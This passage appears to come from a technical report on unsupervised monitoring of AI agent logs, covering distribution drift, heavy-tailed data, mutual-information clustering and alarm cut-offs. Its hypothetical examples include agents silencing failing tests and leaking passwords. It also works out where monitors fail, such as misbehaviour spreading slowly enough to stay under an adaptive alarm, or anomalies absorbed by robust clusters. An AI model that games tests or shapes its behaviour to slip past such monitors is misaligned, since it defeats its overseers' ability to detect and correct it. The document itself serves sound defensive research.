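Several of the Clio results came from a limited period, such as the check on Anthropic's classifiers, which used two weeks of conversations. A permanent monitor has to work for months or years, while customers come and go and the operator replaces the model, its instructions and its tools. These changes can shift the distribution of the data, which statisticians call non-stationarity, or drift. Drift can make legitimate new behaviour look anomalous, and it can hide misbehaviour within a larger, harmless change.

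### What changes in a deployed system

The distribution of records at time $t$ can be written as

$$p_t(x) = \sum_k w_t(k)\,p(x \mid k, v_t),$$

where $w_t(k)$ is the share of the traffic that belongs to task $k$, and $v_t$ is the version of the system, meaning the model together with its prompt and tools. New users, new tasks and daily or weekly cycles change the shares $w_t$. A new model, prompt or tool changes how the system does each task, $p(x \mid k, v_t)$.

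A new embedding model changes $x$ itself rather than either of these. The twelfth number in one model's embeddings has no relation to the twelfth number in another's, so a program that clustered both models' embeddings together would find one cluster from before the switch and one from after it. The operator has to embed the stored log again, which is possible only if the raw text still exists. Replacing the model that summarises the records causes a milder version of the same problem, and the operator then has to summarise the old records again before embedding them.

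The mix of tasks can change substantially in a few months. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, found that simple factual look-ups fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks in conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024, while text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) found that requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of use in Microsoft's assistant for businesses over 114 days in 2025. Programming requests also fell, perhaps because programmers had moved to other tools, though the paper doesn't confirm this. If so, an operator's logs can change because of products it doesn't run.

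Studies disagree about whether such drift comes from new users or from existing users changing their habits. Hicke and Tomlinson followed about 12,000 people and found that individuals changed little. Changes across the whole population were about three times as large, because later users differed from earlier ones. But *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found large changes within users. Between their first three active months and their last three, the share of "expressing" messages (which neither ask for information nor request a task) rose by 9.6 to 16.2 percentage points, depending on the country. People who joined in 2022–23 changed at the same dates as people who joined in 2024, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two groups. An operator can avoid much of the drift by comparing each account with its own past if the drift comes mainly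 from new users, but that comparison also drifts if everyone changes at once.

A few automated accounts can also shift the totals. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that one topic grew from 34% of conversations in January 2025 to 60% in June. Its data come from WildChat, a public collection gathered by offering free access to OpenAI's models. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the later part of WildChat contains huge spikes of prompts built from identical templates, so the growth may not reflect a change in ordinary people's interests. A monitor would have to handle these spikes whether or not they explain the growth.

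Model versions and users tend to change at the same time. In *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), the share of conversations about programming was 52% lower with GPT-4o than with the older GPT-3.5, and the share of role-play was 186% higher. People mostly used GPT-4o later, so these differences could be due to the model, the passage of time, or both.

How people use AI also varies by the hour. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations and found that use depended heavily on context and device. GeekWire (2025) reports that work and technical questions dominated on desktop computers during business hours, while health was the leading topic on phones all day. Microsoft AI's web summary of the research, also titled *It's About Time* (2025), describes a February spike in conversations about Valentine's Day and differences between weekdays and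 weekends, so a monitor that compares Monday with Sunday will detect a change every week.

### The ten sessions after an update

In the original ten-session example, isolating the outlier gave the highest mutual information. Suppose the operator updates the agent partway through. Five typical sessions from before the update keep the type (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) over reading, editing and network use. The outlier, with type (0.50, 0.20, 0.30), also comes from before the update. The four sessions after the update have type (0.30, 0.68, 0.02), because the new version edits more and reads less. All nine sessions other than the outlier are honest.

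| How the ten sessions are divided | Mutual information (nats) |
|---|---|
| Before the update / after it | 0.086 |
| Five typical earlier sessions / the rest | 0.068 |
| The outlier / the other nine | 0.048 |

The criterion selects the split by date, which, with 50 calls per session, is nearly 200 million times as likely as the split that isolates the outlier. Longer sessions would increase this ratio. The criterion has correctly found the largest difference in the log, which comes from the update rather than the outlier.

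In this example, isolating the outlier and splitting by date score equally when the update moves about 28 percentage points from reading to editing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by roughly that much in their share of file modifications in *GameLogicBench*. In larger logs, a much smaller shift can give the split by date the higher score. If one session in a thousand is the outlier and the update comes halfway through the log, about three points is enough.

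The log still contains enough information to find the outlier. If a program ranks the ten sessions by their divergence from the average type instead of dividing them into two groups, the outlier comes first with 0.376 nats. The updated sessions score 0.126 and the earlier typical ones 0.069. But this ranking is least reliable just after a release. When the log contains only one of the four updated sessions, that session scores 0.264, almost as much as the outlier's 0.282, so a reviewer would see honest work by the new version near the top of the list.

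### Why mutual information from different periods is hard to compare

An operator might instead compute the mutual information separately for each month and look for a rise. *Cross Mutual Information* (Gohil, Cliff and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can mislead because a value computed from one month's data is conditional on that month, $I(X;Y \mid T=t)$, and conditioning can add or remove information that $X$ and $Y$ share.

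The score can rise even when no session's behaviour has changed. In the original log of ten sessions, isolating the outlier from the nine typical sessions scores 0.043 nats. Among the six sessions from before the update, isolating the same outlier scores 0.061 nats, only because it makes up a sixth of the log instead of a tenth. A real change can also leave the score about the same. In one of Gohil and colleagues' simulations, three conditions had similar mutual information although the data in two of them had moved to a different region, so someone tracking only mutual information would have missed the move.

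Their alternative takes the relationship between $X$ and $Y$ from one distribution, $q$, and measures how strongly it appears in records from another, $p$:

$$CI_{pq} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\left[\ln\frac{q(x,y)}{q(x)\,q(y)}\right].$$

Gohil and colleagues call $q$ the reference distribution, but nobody has to certify its records as clean. In the terms used for logs, it is therefore closer to a comparison group. When $p$ and $q$ are the same, cross mutual information equals ordinary mutual information. Unlike ordinary mutual information, it can be negative, which happens when the new records contradict the old relationship. It can also score a single new record, because only $q$ has to be estimated.

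Take the six earlier sessions as $q$, already divided into the outlier and the five typical ones. A new session can then be scored under each label:

| New session | Labelled typical | Labelled outlying |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, after the update (0.30, 0.68, 0.02) | 0.024 | −0.252 |
| A repeat of the outlier (0.50, 0.20, 0.30) | −0.327 | 0.250 |
| Honest, with a new network tool (0.30, 0.40, 0.30) | −0.327 | 0.250 |

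The first two rows show what an operator would want. The shift from reading to editing has no effect, because the balance between those two actions was the same in both earlier groups and so didn't help distinguish them. The last row shows the method's limit, where an update gives the agent a legitimate reason to use the network and its honest sessions get exactly the same score as the misbehaving one.

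The method depends on earlier data that cover the new behaviour. If the agent gets a tool that never appears in $q$, the ratio in the formula is undefined. If $X$ and $Y$ were independent in $q$, the result is zero whatever the new records contain. Gohil and colleagues suggest checking coverage by comparing the distance from new records to their nearest old records with the usual distance between neighbouring old records. Adding the new records to $q$ improves coverage, but then the result depends on how many were added. Gohil and colleagues tested the measure only on simulated data and had brain imaging in mind, so its value for agent logs is still conjecture.

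### What drift has done to existing detectors

The best long-term evidence comes from network security. *AnoShift* (Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues, 2022) used ten years of traffic sent to decoy computers at Kyoto University. Eleven detectors were trained on data from 2006 to 2010 and tested on separate data from the same years and on two later periods. The table gives the AUC of four of the detectors. Deep SVDD is a neural network that learns to map its training data into a small sphere, and the BERT model predicts hidden parts of each record.

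| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.27 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.35 |
| Deep SVDD | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| BERT model | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.28 |

An AUC of 0.27 is much worse than guessing, and means the detector usually gave normal traffic a higher anomaly score than an attack. Normal traffic had moved far from the training data, while the new attacks resembled the normal traffic of earlier years. One likely cause was that DNS traffic (requests that look up internet addresses) jumped from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. The best of the eleven detectors scored 0.50 on the last period.

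Dragoi and colleagues also trained a new BERT model each year, partly on the new data and partly to reproduce the previous year's predictions. This raised the AUC by about 3% on average over ordinary training, a small gain compared with these losses. The decoys receive almost only hostile traffic, and attacks made up 89.5% of the data, so the exact figures are unlikely to apply to logs where misbehaviour is rare. But the BERT result shows that a detector can work well for three years and then fail abruptly.

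Changes in log format can harm a detector as much as changes in behaviour. *VoBERT* (Hofman, 2023) cites a study of a Microsoft service in which 30.3% of message types were new or altered between versions 1.0 and 8.0. Hofman tested LogBERT, a detector that learns from normal sequences of messages, on three public datasets. By changing only which sequences went into the training and test sets, he raised the share of normal test sequences with unfamiliar message types from 1% to over 80%. LogBERT's Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures agreement with the correct labels, fell by 90%. Its earlier success had depended on a simple rule that happened to suit the original split. On security data from a large bank, that rule did worse than guessing.

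Hofman's own detector represents each message by its meaning, so a reworded message stays close to the original. It was more stable than LogBERT on the public data but only as stable at the bank. Language model summaries should give similar protection when a tool is renamed or its output is reformatted, but they can't help when the agent's behaviour itself changes.

*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series across Heterogeneous Domains* (Jacob and Diao, 2025) tries to separate the two kinds of variation. It uses performance records from 93 runs of data-processing programs under different settings and workloads. A network learns to separate features that depend on the settings from features that don't, and looks for anomalies only in the second group. The two main versions of the network reached F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.76 at their best thresholds, compared with 0.66 for the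 best existing detector. A similar approach is feasible for AI systems because the operator usually knows which version produced each transcript. However, if a release introduced a fault into most of its runs, the network could treat the fault as a feature of the new version and ignore it.

The most direct test on language model agents is by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*. Their detector monitors applications in which several agents work together. It learns to reconstruct the features of good runs, such as running time, number of tools and the text the agents write, and flags runs that it reconstructs badly. They altered a travel-planning application in two ways without retraining the detector:

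| Application | Good runs flagged | Anomalies caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 25% | 95% | 0.850 |
| One agent's description reworded | 27% | 90% | 0.815 |
| A weather tool added | 89% | 100% | 0.555 |

With the new tool, the detector flagged nearly every run, which made it almost useless. This result comes from a single application, and the detector was already raising false alarms on a quarter of good runs before the change. LumiMAS also passes its alarms to a language model, which removed about 60% of the false ones on average in the main tests. If the model removed the same share after a tool change, about 36% of good runs would still raise an alarm.

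Solomon and colleagues recommend periodic retraining, which takes less than five minutes on a graphics processor. Getting the training data takes more work. They trained the detector on over 2,000 simulated good runs for each application, and an operator would need new ones after each major change. Without a trusted set, the operator could only retrain on recent runs, including whatever misbehaviour they contain.

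### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is a sliding window. The program clusters only the most recent records, such as those of the last seven days, and repeats this as new records arrive. A window of whole weeks gives every weekday equal weight. But a short window contains few examples of rare behaviour. Suppose a service handles 10,000 runs a day and one run in 100,000 leaks a password. About half of all seven-day windows would contain no leak. A 90-day window would contain nine on average, but if normal behaviour drifted as fast as it did in *AI in the Enterprise*, most of that change would fall within the window.

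Another option is to cluster each version's records separately. For the six sessions from before the update, isolating the outlier scores 0.061 nats, while isolating a typical session scores 0.005, so the outlier is easy to find again. However, this method doesn't compare the versions. If a new version silences failing tests in every run, its log is uniform, and clustering within it finds nothing. In that case, the split by date would have correctly flagged the change. An operator who groups by version therefore still needs someone to compare each release with the old version and review what changed.

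Instead of clustering each period alone, a program can choose the groups $G$ that say most about the tool calls $Z$ once the period $T$ is known:

$$I(G;Z \mid T) = \sum_t p(t)\,I(G;Z \mid T=t).$$

The total information is the sum of two parts, $I(G,T;Z) = I(T;Z) + I(G;Z \mid T)$. For the ten sessions, 0.086 of the 0.123 nats come from the update (the first part) and 0.037 from the outlier (the second), so maximising the second part ignores the update. The same formula works for daily and weekly cycles if $T$ includes the hour of the week.

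Finer periods make the estimate worse, because it counts chance differences between groups as information. Even when tool use doesn't depend on the group, an estimate from $n$ independent calls averages about $(K-1)(J-1)/2n$ nats for $K$ groups and $J$ tools. With two groups, 30 tools and a million calls, this is a negligible 0.000015 nats. Dividing the same calls by hour of the week and by ten versions makes 1,680 groups and raises it to 0.024 nats, more than half of what the outlier contributed above.

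When clustering is conditioned on time, the labels can also change meaning between months. Swapping the labels of groups 1 and 2 in one month doesn't change the score, so group 1 could be code repairs in March and database work in April. To follow a group over time, a program has to match clusters across successive windows, for example by pairing each new cluster with the nearest old one. Clusters that have no match or have suddenly grown then go to a reviewer.

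The matching depends on how the program measures distance. In straight-line distance, the updated sessions are nearly as close to the outlier (0.59) as to the earlier typical sessions (0.57). The Kullback-Leibler divergence separates them much more clearly, at 0.62 nats from the outlier and 0.35 from the typical sessions. K-means adds errors when the data have no natural gaps, because a cluster boundary can move between windows even if behaviour hasn't changed. A cluster may then appear to split, merge or vanish.

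Change-point tests look for the date when behaviour changed. For each candidate date, the program measures how much the records before it differ from the records after it, and reports a change if the difference is larger than chance would explain. One standard statistic is $2N\,I(T;Z)$, where $N$ is the number of calls. For the ten sessions it is 86. If behaviour had not changed, it would exceed 6 only about 5% of the time for a date fixed in advance. Testing many dates requires a stricter threshold. Calls within a session also depend on one another, so chance differences are larger than they would be if the calls were independent. Gohil and colleagues handle such dependence by shuffling whole blocks of data instead of single observations to estimate how large chance differences can be.

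An abrupt update is easy to detect this way, but subtle changes take longer. Jacob and Diao warn that popular drift tests need a lot of data from after the change. If an update shifts only one percentage point of calls from reading to editing, the statistic reaches the 5% threshold after roughly 50,000 calls. Even then, the test shows only when the change happened and how large it was, so a reviewer still has to find out whether it was harmless.

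### How fast should a monitor forget?

Many monitors forget gradually instead of using a fixed window. Suppose one tracks the share of coding runs in which the agent edits a test immediately after it fails, as in the billing example. If $s_t$ is that share on day $t$, the monitor's estimate of normal is

$$m_t = (1-\lambda)\,m_{t-1} + \lambda\,s_t,$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight of the newest day. The monitor raises an alarm when $s_t$ exceeds the previous estimate by more than a margin $h$, say one percentage point.

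If a fault raises the share by $r$ points a day, the estimate rises too, and the gap between them settles at $r/\lambda$. The fault therefore never raises an alarm if $r$ is below $\lambda h$. Suppose instead that a new release harmlessly raises the share by ten points because it updates outdated tests more often. The gap starts at ten points and shrinks by a fraction $\lambda$ each day, and the alarms continue until it falls below $h$.

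| Weight of the newest day | Fastest unnoticed spread, per 30 days | Days of false alarms after the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 points | 4 |
| 0.1 | 3 points | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 points | 230 |

With a weight of 0.1, misbehaviour could spread to more than a third of all runs within a year without triggering an alarm. With a weight of 0.01, reviewers would face false alarms for more than seven months after a single release, and another release would probably come before they stopped. Changing $\lambda$ can't solve both problems because, for small weights, the fastest unnoticed daily spread multiplied by the number of days of false alarms is always about $h\ln(10/h)$, or 2.3 here. A smaller margin would reduce this product, but then normal differences between weekdays and weekends would trigger alarms.

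Operators know the date of each release, which the formula doesn't use. They can use a small $\lambda$ and, whenever they change the model, prompt or tools, restart the estimate after a reviewer has compared runs from before and after. This replaces months of repeated alarms with one review, but any fault the reviewer misses will then be treated as normal. It also doesn't help with drift that has no release date, such as the gradual arrival of new users, which would look much like a trick spreading slowly from one account to another.

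## What do heavy tails do to clusters and alarms?

A monitor can raise far too many alarms even when normal behaviour never changes, because ordinary use already includes many rare sessions and extreme measurements. "Heavy tail" refers to two separate problems here. Categories have a heavy tail when a few kinds of session dominate and a huge number of harmless kinds are each rare, which makes novelty a poor sign of misbehaviour. Measured values, such as the length of a run or its distance from a cluster's centre, have a heavy tail when extreme values occur much more often than a normal curve predicts. These extreme values distort cluster centres and cut-offs.

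### How often kinds of use recur

The tail of categories can look heavier or lighter depending on how finely an analyst divides them. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) collects real conversations with language models and sorts them into 36 topics. Business and finance accounts for 9.3% of the dataset, politics and elections for 0.3%, and fiction for 0.1%. At that level of detail no topic is very rare, since even fiction would have about 1,000 conversations in a log of a million.

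Individual queries recur much less. A semantic cache stores earlier queries with their answers and reuses an answer when a new query is similar enough to an old one. A query with no match is new in much the same sense as a record that triggers a novelty alarm. *Category-Aware Semantic Caching for Heterogeneous LLM Workloads* (2025) reports that 55% of requests for code matched an earlier one, compared with 12% of chat messages and 8% of financial queries. Weighted by traffic, about two thirds of queries had no match. This share overstates how many queries were new, because caches delete old entries.

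The same paper reports that queries about code and documentation follow Zipf's law, under which the $k$th most common query has a frequency proportional to $k^{-a}$, with $a \approx 1.2$, and that the top 10% of queries make up 45% of traffic. With that exponent, however, the top 10% of 1,000 distinct queries would make up about 83% of traffic, so both the exponent and the 45% figure are best treated as rough.

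Usage is also uneven across users. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that most users of one platform sent few requests, and to a small number of models, while a few users sent very many requests. One heavy user's odd habit can therefore look like a common kind of session.

### The floor under novelty alarms

An analyst can estimate how often an alarm on novelty will go off without knowing how many kinds of session exist. The method is the Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. If a log has $N$ sessions, and $N_1$ of them are the only one of their kind, then

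$$P(\text{the next session is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

To see why, suppose we remove a random session from the log and treat it as a new arrival. It is new to the rest of the log exactly when it was the only one of its kind, which has probability $N_1/N$. If the sessions are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, the next session is in almost the same position as the one we removed.

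Suppose 20,000 of 1,000,000 sessions are each the only one of their kind. About 2% of future sessions will then be of an unseen kind, so a service with 10,000 sessions a day will get about 200 novelty alarms a day. If a new kind of misbehaviour appears once in 100,000 sessions, reviewers will read about 2,000 harmless sessions for each case they find. Drift would raise the alarm rate further, because new users and releases bring new kinds of session.

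Collecting more data hardly helps when the tail is heavy. Under Zipf's law with an exponent of 1.2 and no limit on the number of kinds, the share of new sessions that belong to unseen kinds falls in proportion to $N^{-1/6}$, where $N$ is the number of sessions in the log. A log ten times as large would lower that share from 2% to about 1.4%, and halving it would take 64 times as many sessions.

The analyst can define kinds more broadly, which lowers $N_1$. With only 36 topics, almost no session would be of a new kind. But the billing run would then count as a conversation about software, so the alarm would miss it as well.

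Another option is to raise an alarm only after a kind of session has recurred several times. The probability that the next session is the $r$th of its kind is about $rN_r/N$, where $N_r$ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly $r$ times. Under the same version of Zipf's law, sessions that are the fifth of their kind are about 6% as common as sessions of an unseen kind, so an alarm on the fifth occurrence would go off about 11 times a day instead of 200. This works for detecting an agent that keeps reusing a trick, but it misses any misbehaviour that happens fewer than five times.

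Clustering doesn't remove this problem. K-means and mutual-information clustering tend to absorb rare kinds of behaviour into larger clusters, and HDBSCAN can leave them ungrouped. None of the three methods separates harmful kinds from harmless ones.

### How one extreme value takes over a cluster

Conversation lengths are often heavy-tailed. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), a collection of about 14,000 coding conversations, 76.1% had just one request and one response. The number of characters per conversation looked roughly log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. *ServeGen* (2025) examined 12 hours of requests to the model DeepSeek-R1 and found 57,205 conversations with several turns among almost two million requests. If each of the remaining requests was a separate conversation, only about 3% of conversations had more than one turn. Long conversations are therefore unusual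 on such a service, but thousands still occur every hour.

K-means is sensitive to extreme values because each centre is an average. Suppose 100 agent runs consist of 50 quick ones of 60 seconds, 49 slow ones of 600 seconds, and one that waited overnight for approval and took 30,000 seconds. An analyst asks for two clusters, and the algorithm happens to start with the quick runs in one and the rest in the other.

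The overnight run pulls the second centre from 600 to 1,188 seconds. The slow runs are now 588 seconds from their own centre but only 540 from the centre of the quick runs, so the algorithm moves all 49 of them to the quick cluster. The overnight run is now alone in its cluster, and the clusters no longer make the useful distinction between quick and slow work. The small-cluster rule would flag the overnight run, although the AI did nothing wrong in it.

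More clusters don't necessarily solve this. By a standard result for a single measurement and a large number of clusters, the best positions for k-means centres have a density proportional to the cube root of the data's density, so sparse regions get more than their share of centres. If the data follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model of heavy tails, about half the centres would lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, where only 0.6% of the records are. If the data were normally distributed, about 2% of the centres would be that far out. The share is somewhat lower in a finite log, and the effect weakens in embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, where centres follow the records more closely.

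Many embedding models also scale every embedding to length 1. No two records can then be more than 2 apart, so a single record can't move a cluster's centre very far. Extreme values are therefore mainly a problem for raw measurements such as running time, token counts and numbers of tool calls. Rare categories remain a problem for embeddings, whether or not they are scaled.

### What a cut-off of four standard deviations flags

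A simple alarm flags any record more than four standard deviations from the mean. Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on the shape of the distribution, even among distributions with the same mean and standard deviation.

| Distribution of harmless records | Flagged per million at four standard deviations | Cut-off that flags 63 per million |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 63 | 4 |
| Student t, three degrees of freedom | about 6,200 | about 19 |
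| Log-normal, logarithm with a standard deviation of 1 | about 9,900 | about 21 |

An operator who assumes a normal curve and expects 63 false alarms per million would get about 100 times as many if the data follow the Student distribution. Raising the cut-off to 19 standard deviations brings the rate back to 63 per million, but the alarm then misses misbehaviour at 10 or 15 standard deviations. No cut-off of this kind would catch the billing run, because its 74 seconds and 6,000 tokens are ordinary.

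### Very large activations

An operator who clusters a model's activations faces a different kind of heavy tail, in which a few coordinates within each record can be far larger than the rest. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a model has massive activations if the largest value in its hidden states is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median size.

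Maximum activation values differ greatly between models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B and a 7B OLMo model. Where the values were very large, one or two directions explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the affected layers, while other models needed hundreds of directions. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) reports that training conditions also matter, citing a 1.4-billion-parameter model that lacked the usual outliers when trained with a different optimiser.

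These values are not signs of strange behaviour. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found them in a few fixed coordinates, mostly on the first token and on tokens with little meaning, such as full stops. The values persisted through the middle layers and shrank in the final ones. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that the affected hidden states in Qwen3-4B kept nearly the same size and direction across tasks and inputs.

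A coordinate with the same value in every record doesn't affect the distances between records, but a large coordinate that varies even slightly can dominate them. Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 8,000 and a standard deviation of 80, which is 1% of the mean, while each of 1,500 other coordinates has a standard deviation of 1. The large coordinate then accounts for about 81% of the total variance, and k-means will group records mostly by that coordinate.

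Averaging over tokens can cause a similar error. If only the first token has the value 8,000, it adds 80 to the average of a 100-token run and 8 to the average of a 1,000-token run. The clusters may then reflect the length of the runs rather than their content.

Leaving out the first token or rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation would reduce both effects. But if the misbehaviour itself changes a massive activation, deleting the affected tokens or coordinates would remove that evidence, and rescaling would reduce its weight to that of any other coordinate.

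### Estimating mutual information from heavy-tailed data

The clustering score that Ohl and colleagues describe is fairly robust to extreme values because it depends only on cluster probabilities, so a run with a billion tokens counts no more in the average than any other run. Extreme values can still affect which clusters the model finds. In a logistic regression, for example, records far from the boundary get confident labels almost regardless of where the boundary is, so they raise the score without helping to locate the boundary.

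Measuring the mutual information between two continuous quantities is much harder, because there are no cluster probabilities to use and the program needs an estimator. An analyst might want to know how much a request's embedding reveals about the response's embedding, or how closely token counts and running times are related. KSG, a classical method, uses distances between neighbouring points. MINE and InfoNCE train a neural network to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones, and MINDE uses a diffusion model, the kind of network in many image generators.

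Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, tested such estimators on 40 artificial tasks with known answers. Each task had ten samples of 10,000 points. Some used Student distributions in which the two quantities, $X$ and $Y$, were uncorrelated but still informative about each other. To generate such data, a program draws independent normal values $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$ and multiplies both by the same random factor:

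$$X = \tilde X\sqrt{\nu/U}, \qquad Y = \tilde Y\sqrt{\nu/U},$$

where $U$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. When $U$ is close to zero, $X$ and $Y$ are both likely to be extreme. With one degree of freedom and one dimension each, they share 0.22 nats for this reason alone. Token counts and running times might be related in a similar way, if both become extreme in the same few runs.

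All the estimators had difficulty with the Student tasks, and most gave values that were too low when the tails were heaviest. Czyż and colleagues then shortened the tails with the function $\operatorname{asinh}(x) = \ln(x + \sqrt{x^2+1})$, which behaves like a logarithm for large values. This improved the estimates, but they remained much worse than for comparable normal data. Converting each coordinate to a normal distribution helped only slightly. Czyż and colleagues suspect that the information may lie in regions that samples rarely reach, and they call accurate estimation for long-tailed data an open problem.

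*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark with 10,000 points per task, shows that the size of the error varies with the estimator and the true mutual information. The table gives errors in nats for correlated normal and Student data.

| Estimator | Normal, true value 2 | Student, true value 2 | Normal, true value 5 | Student, true value 5 |
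|---|---|---|---|---|
| KSG | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| MINE | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| InfoNCE | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| MINDE | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

Heavy tails made MINE's error nine times as large when the true mutual information was 2 nats, but they hardly affected KSG or MINDE. At 5 nats, KSG did badly on both normal and heavy-tailed data, so the amount of information mattered more than the tails. A heavy tail alone doesn't predict how hard a task will be, since KSG's error at 5 nats was 0.11, much lower than on normal data, for another heavy-tailed distribution, the log-gamma-exponential.

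Foresti and colleagues also built a "rare event channel", which is closer to the problem of rare categories. In it, one uninformative value dominates, and the informative values are rare. When the true mutual information was 3 nats, MINE and InfoNCE were wrong by about 1 nat, compared with about 0.05 on normal data. MINDE was wrong by 0.29 nats.

More data helps some methods. *MINDE* (2023) repeated the 40 tasks from *Beyond Normal* with 100,000 training points. The best version of MINDE came within 0.1 nats of the true value on 35 tasks, including long-tailed ones. MINE did so on 24 and still had trouble with Student data. However, MINDE's own developers ran this comparison, and in the later benchmark, with a tenth as much data, MINDE was no better than KSG at 2 nats.

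KSG's accuracy can depend more on the scale of the data than on the number of points. *Estimation and Confidence Intervals for Mutual Information* (2024) found that KSG did about as well on Student data with three degrees of freedom as on normal data. Cubing every value makes the tails much longer but leaves the true mutual information unchanged, since each original value can be recovered. After cubing, KSG was still clearly biased with 100,000 points, and for cubed log-normal data the bias was about 4% even with two million. Replacing the values with their ranks before running KSG would remove the effect of cubing, because cubing doesn't change their order.

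These errors are a problem for monitoring because they can hide real relationships. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that MINE and InfoNCE compute lower bounds on mutual information, so a low result doesn't show that two quantities are nearly unrelated. If two measures are related only in a few extreme runs, an analyst could easily conclude that they are unrelated and drop one of them.

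### Remedies, and the anomalies they hide

The simplest remedy is to take logarithms of measurements such as running time. In base 10, the logarithms for the quick, slow and overnight runs are 1.78, 2.78 and 4.48. K-means with two clusters now separates quick runs from slow ones and puts the overnight run with the slow ones. The small-cluster rule no longer flags the overnight run, but the distance rule still ranks it first, at 1.67 from its centre compared with 0.03 for the others. But logarithms also shrink differences between large values. An agent that deletes 20,000 files where similar agents delete 10,000 looks no more unusual than one that deletes two files where similar agents delete one.

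A rank transform goes further and keeps only the order of the values. The overnight run would have rank 100 whether it took 30,000 seconds or 601. This protects the cluster centres from extreme values, but it also discards the size of the gap between that run and the others, which may be the only sign that something went wrong.

Instead of changing the data, the analyst can use a cluster model that expects extreme values. Ohl and colleagues mention mixtures of Student distributions as a robust alternative to mixtures of normal ones. When the program updates a cluster's centre from a single measurement, it gives each record an extra weight of

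$$w = \frac{\nu + 1}{\nu + \delta^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the record's distance from the centre in units of the cluster's scale. With $\nu = 3$, a record at a distance of 10 gets about one thirty-fourth of the weight of a record at the centre, so it can hardly move the centre.

The same tolerance can hide a group of anomalies. Suppose that 0.1% of the records lie at a distance of 10 and are spread out as much as the ordinary ones. In a mixture of normal distributions, giving this group its own cluster raises the log-likelihood by roughly 40 nats for each record in the group. In a Student mixture with three degrees of freedom, it slightly lowers the log-likelihood because the main cluster's tail already accounts for the group, so the program would leave the anomalies in the main cluster. Near-identical copies of one exploit could still form a separate cluster, since a very narrow cluster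 fits them much better than a broad tail does. A reviewer can also still use the low weights to choose which records to read.

Trimmed clustering removes extreme records altogether. The analyst chooses what share to remove, and in each round the algorithm sets aside that share, taking the records farthest from their centres, and averages the rest. With a share of 1%, it would set aside the overnight run and recover the quick and slow clusters. The trimmed records should go to a reviewer, because they are the ones a distance rule would have flagged first. Many of them will be harmless, because the algorithm removes the same share even if nothing is wrong. Trimming can also miss real anomalies. For data from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, the most extreme 0.1% begins at about 7.5 standard deviations, so trimming that share would leave misbehaviour at 6 standard deviations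 in the clusters.

Extreme value theory offers a better way to set a cut-off, because it fits the tail directly and doesn't assume a normal curve. The analyst picks a high level $u$, such as the value that 1% of records exceed, and fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which records exceed it:

$$P(X - u > y \mid X > u) \approx \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\beta}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets the scale and $\xi$ measures how heavy the tail is. It is 0 for a normal curve and 1/3 for a Student distribution with three degrees of freedom. If a share $\zeta$ of records exceeds $u$, the cut-off that flags a chosen share $q$ is

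$$x_q = u + \frac{\beta}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{q}{\zeta}\right)^{-\xi} - 1\right].$$

For the Student distribution in the cut-off comparison, $u$ is about 3.4 standard deviations. With $q$ set at 63 per million, the formula gives a cut-off of about 18 standard deviations, close to the true value of 19. The cut-off is much less certain for a small log. With 10,000 records, only 100 exceed $u$, and the typical error in $\xi$, about 0.13, could by itself put the cut-off anywhere from about 13 to 27.

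The method controls how many records the alarm flags, but not how many of them are misbehaving runs. Suppose a million harmless runs follow this Student distribution and another 500 runs misbehave at 15 standard deviations. A cut-off at 19 flags about 63 harmless runs and none of the 500. A cut-off at 4 flags all 500 and about 6,200 harmless runs. If the analyst fits the tail to the whole log, the 500 runs make the tail look heavier, which tends to push the cut-off even further beyond them.

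## How can a detector be tested and tuned without labels?

It is hard to choose a detector's settings or measure its accuracy on an unlabelled log, because reviewers haven't judged any of the sessions. An analyst choosing between alarm cut-offs of 4 and 19 standard deviations, for example, has no reviewers' judgements to check either one against. Some researchers doubt that clustering without labels can detect anomalies at all.

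### Do clusters need labels?

Molan, Borghesi and colleagues (2022) argue in *RUAD* that clustering "cannot detect anomalies in an unsupervised manner". An algorithm can sort records into groups, but in their view, working out how likely each group is to contain anomalies requires labels.

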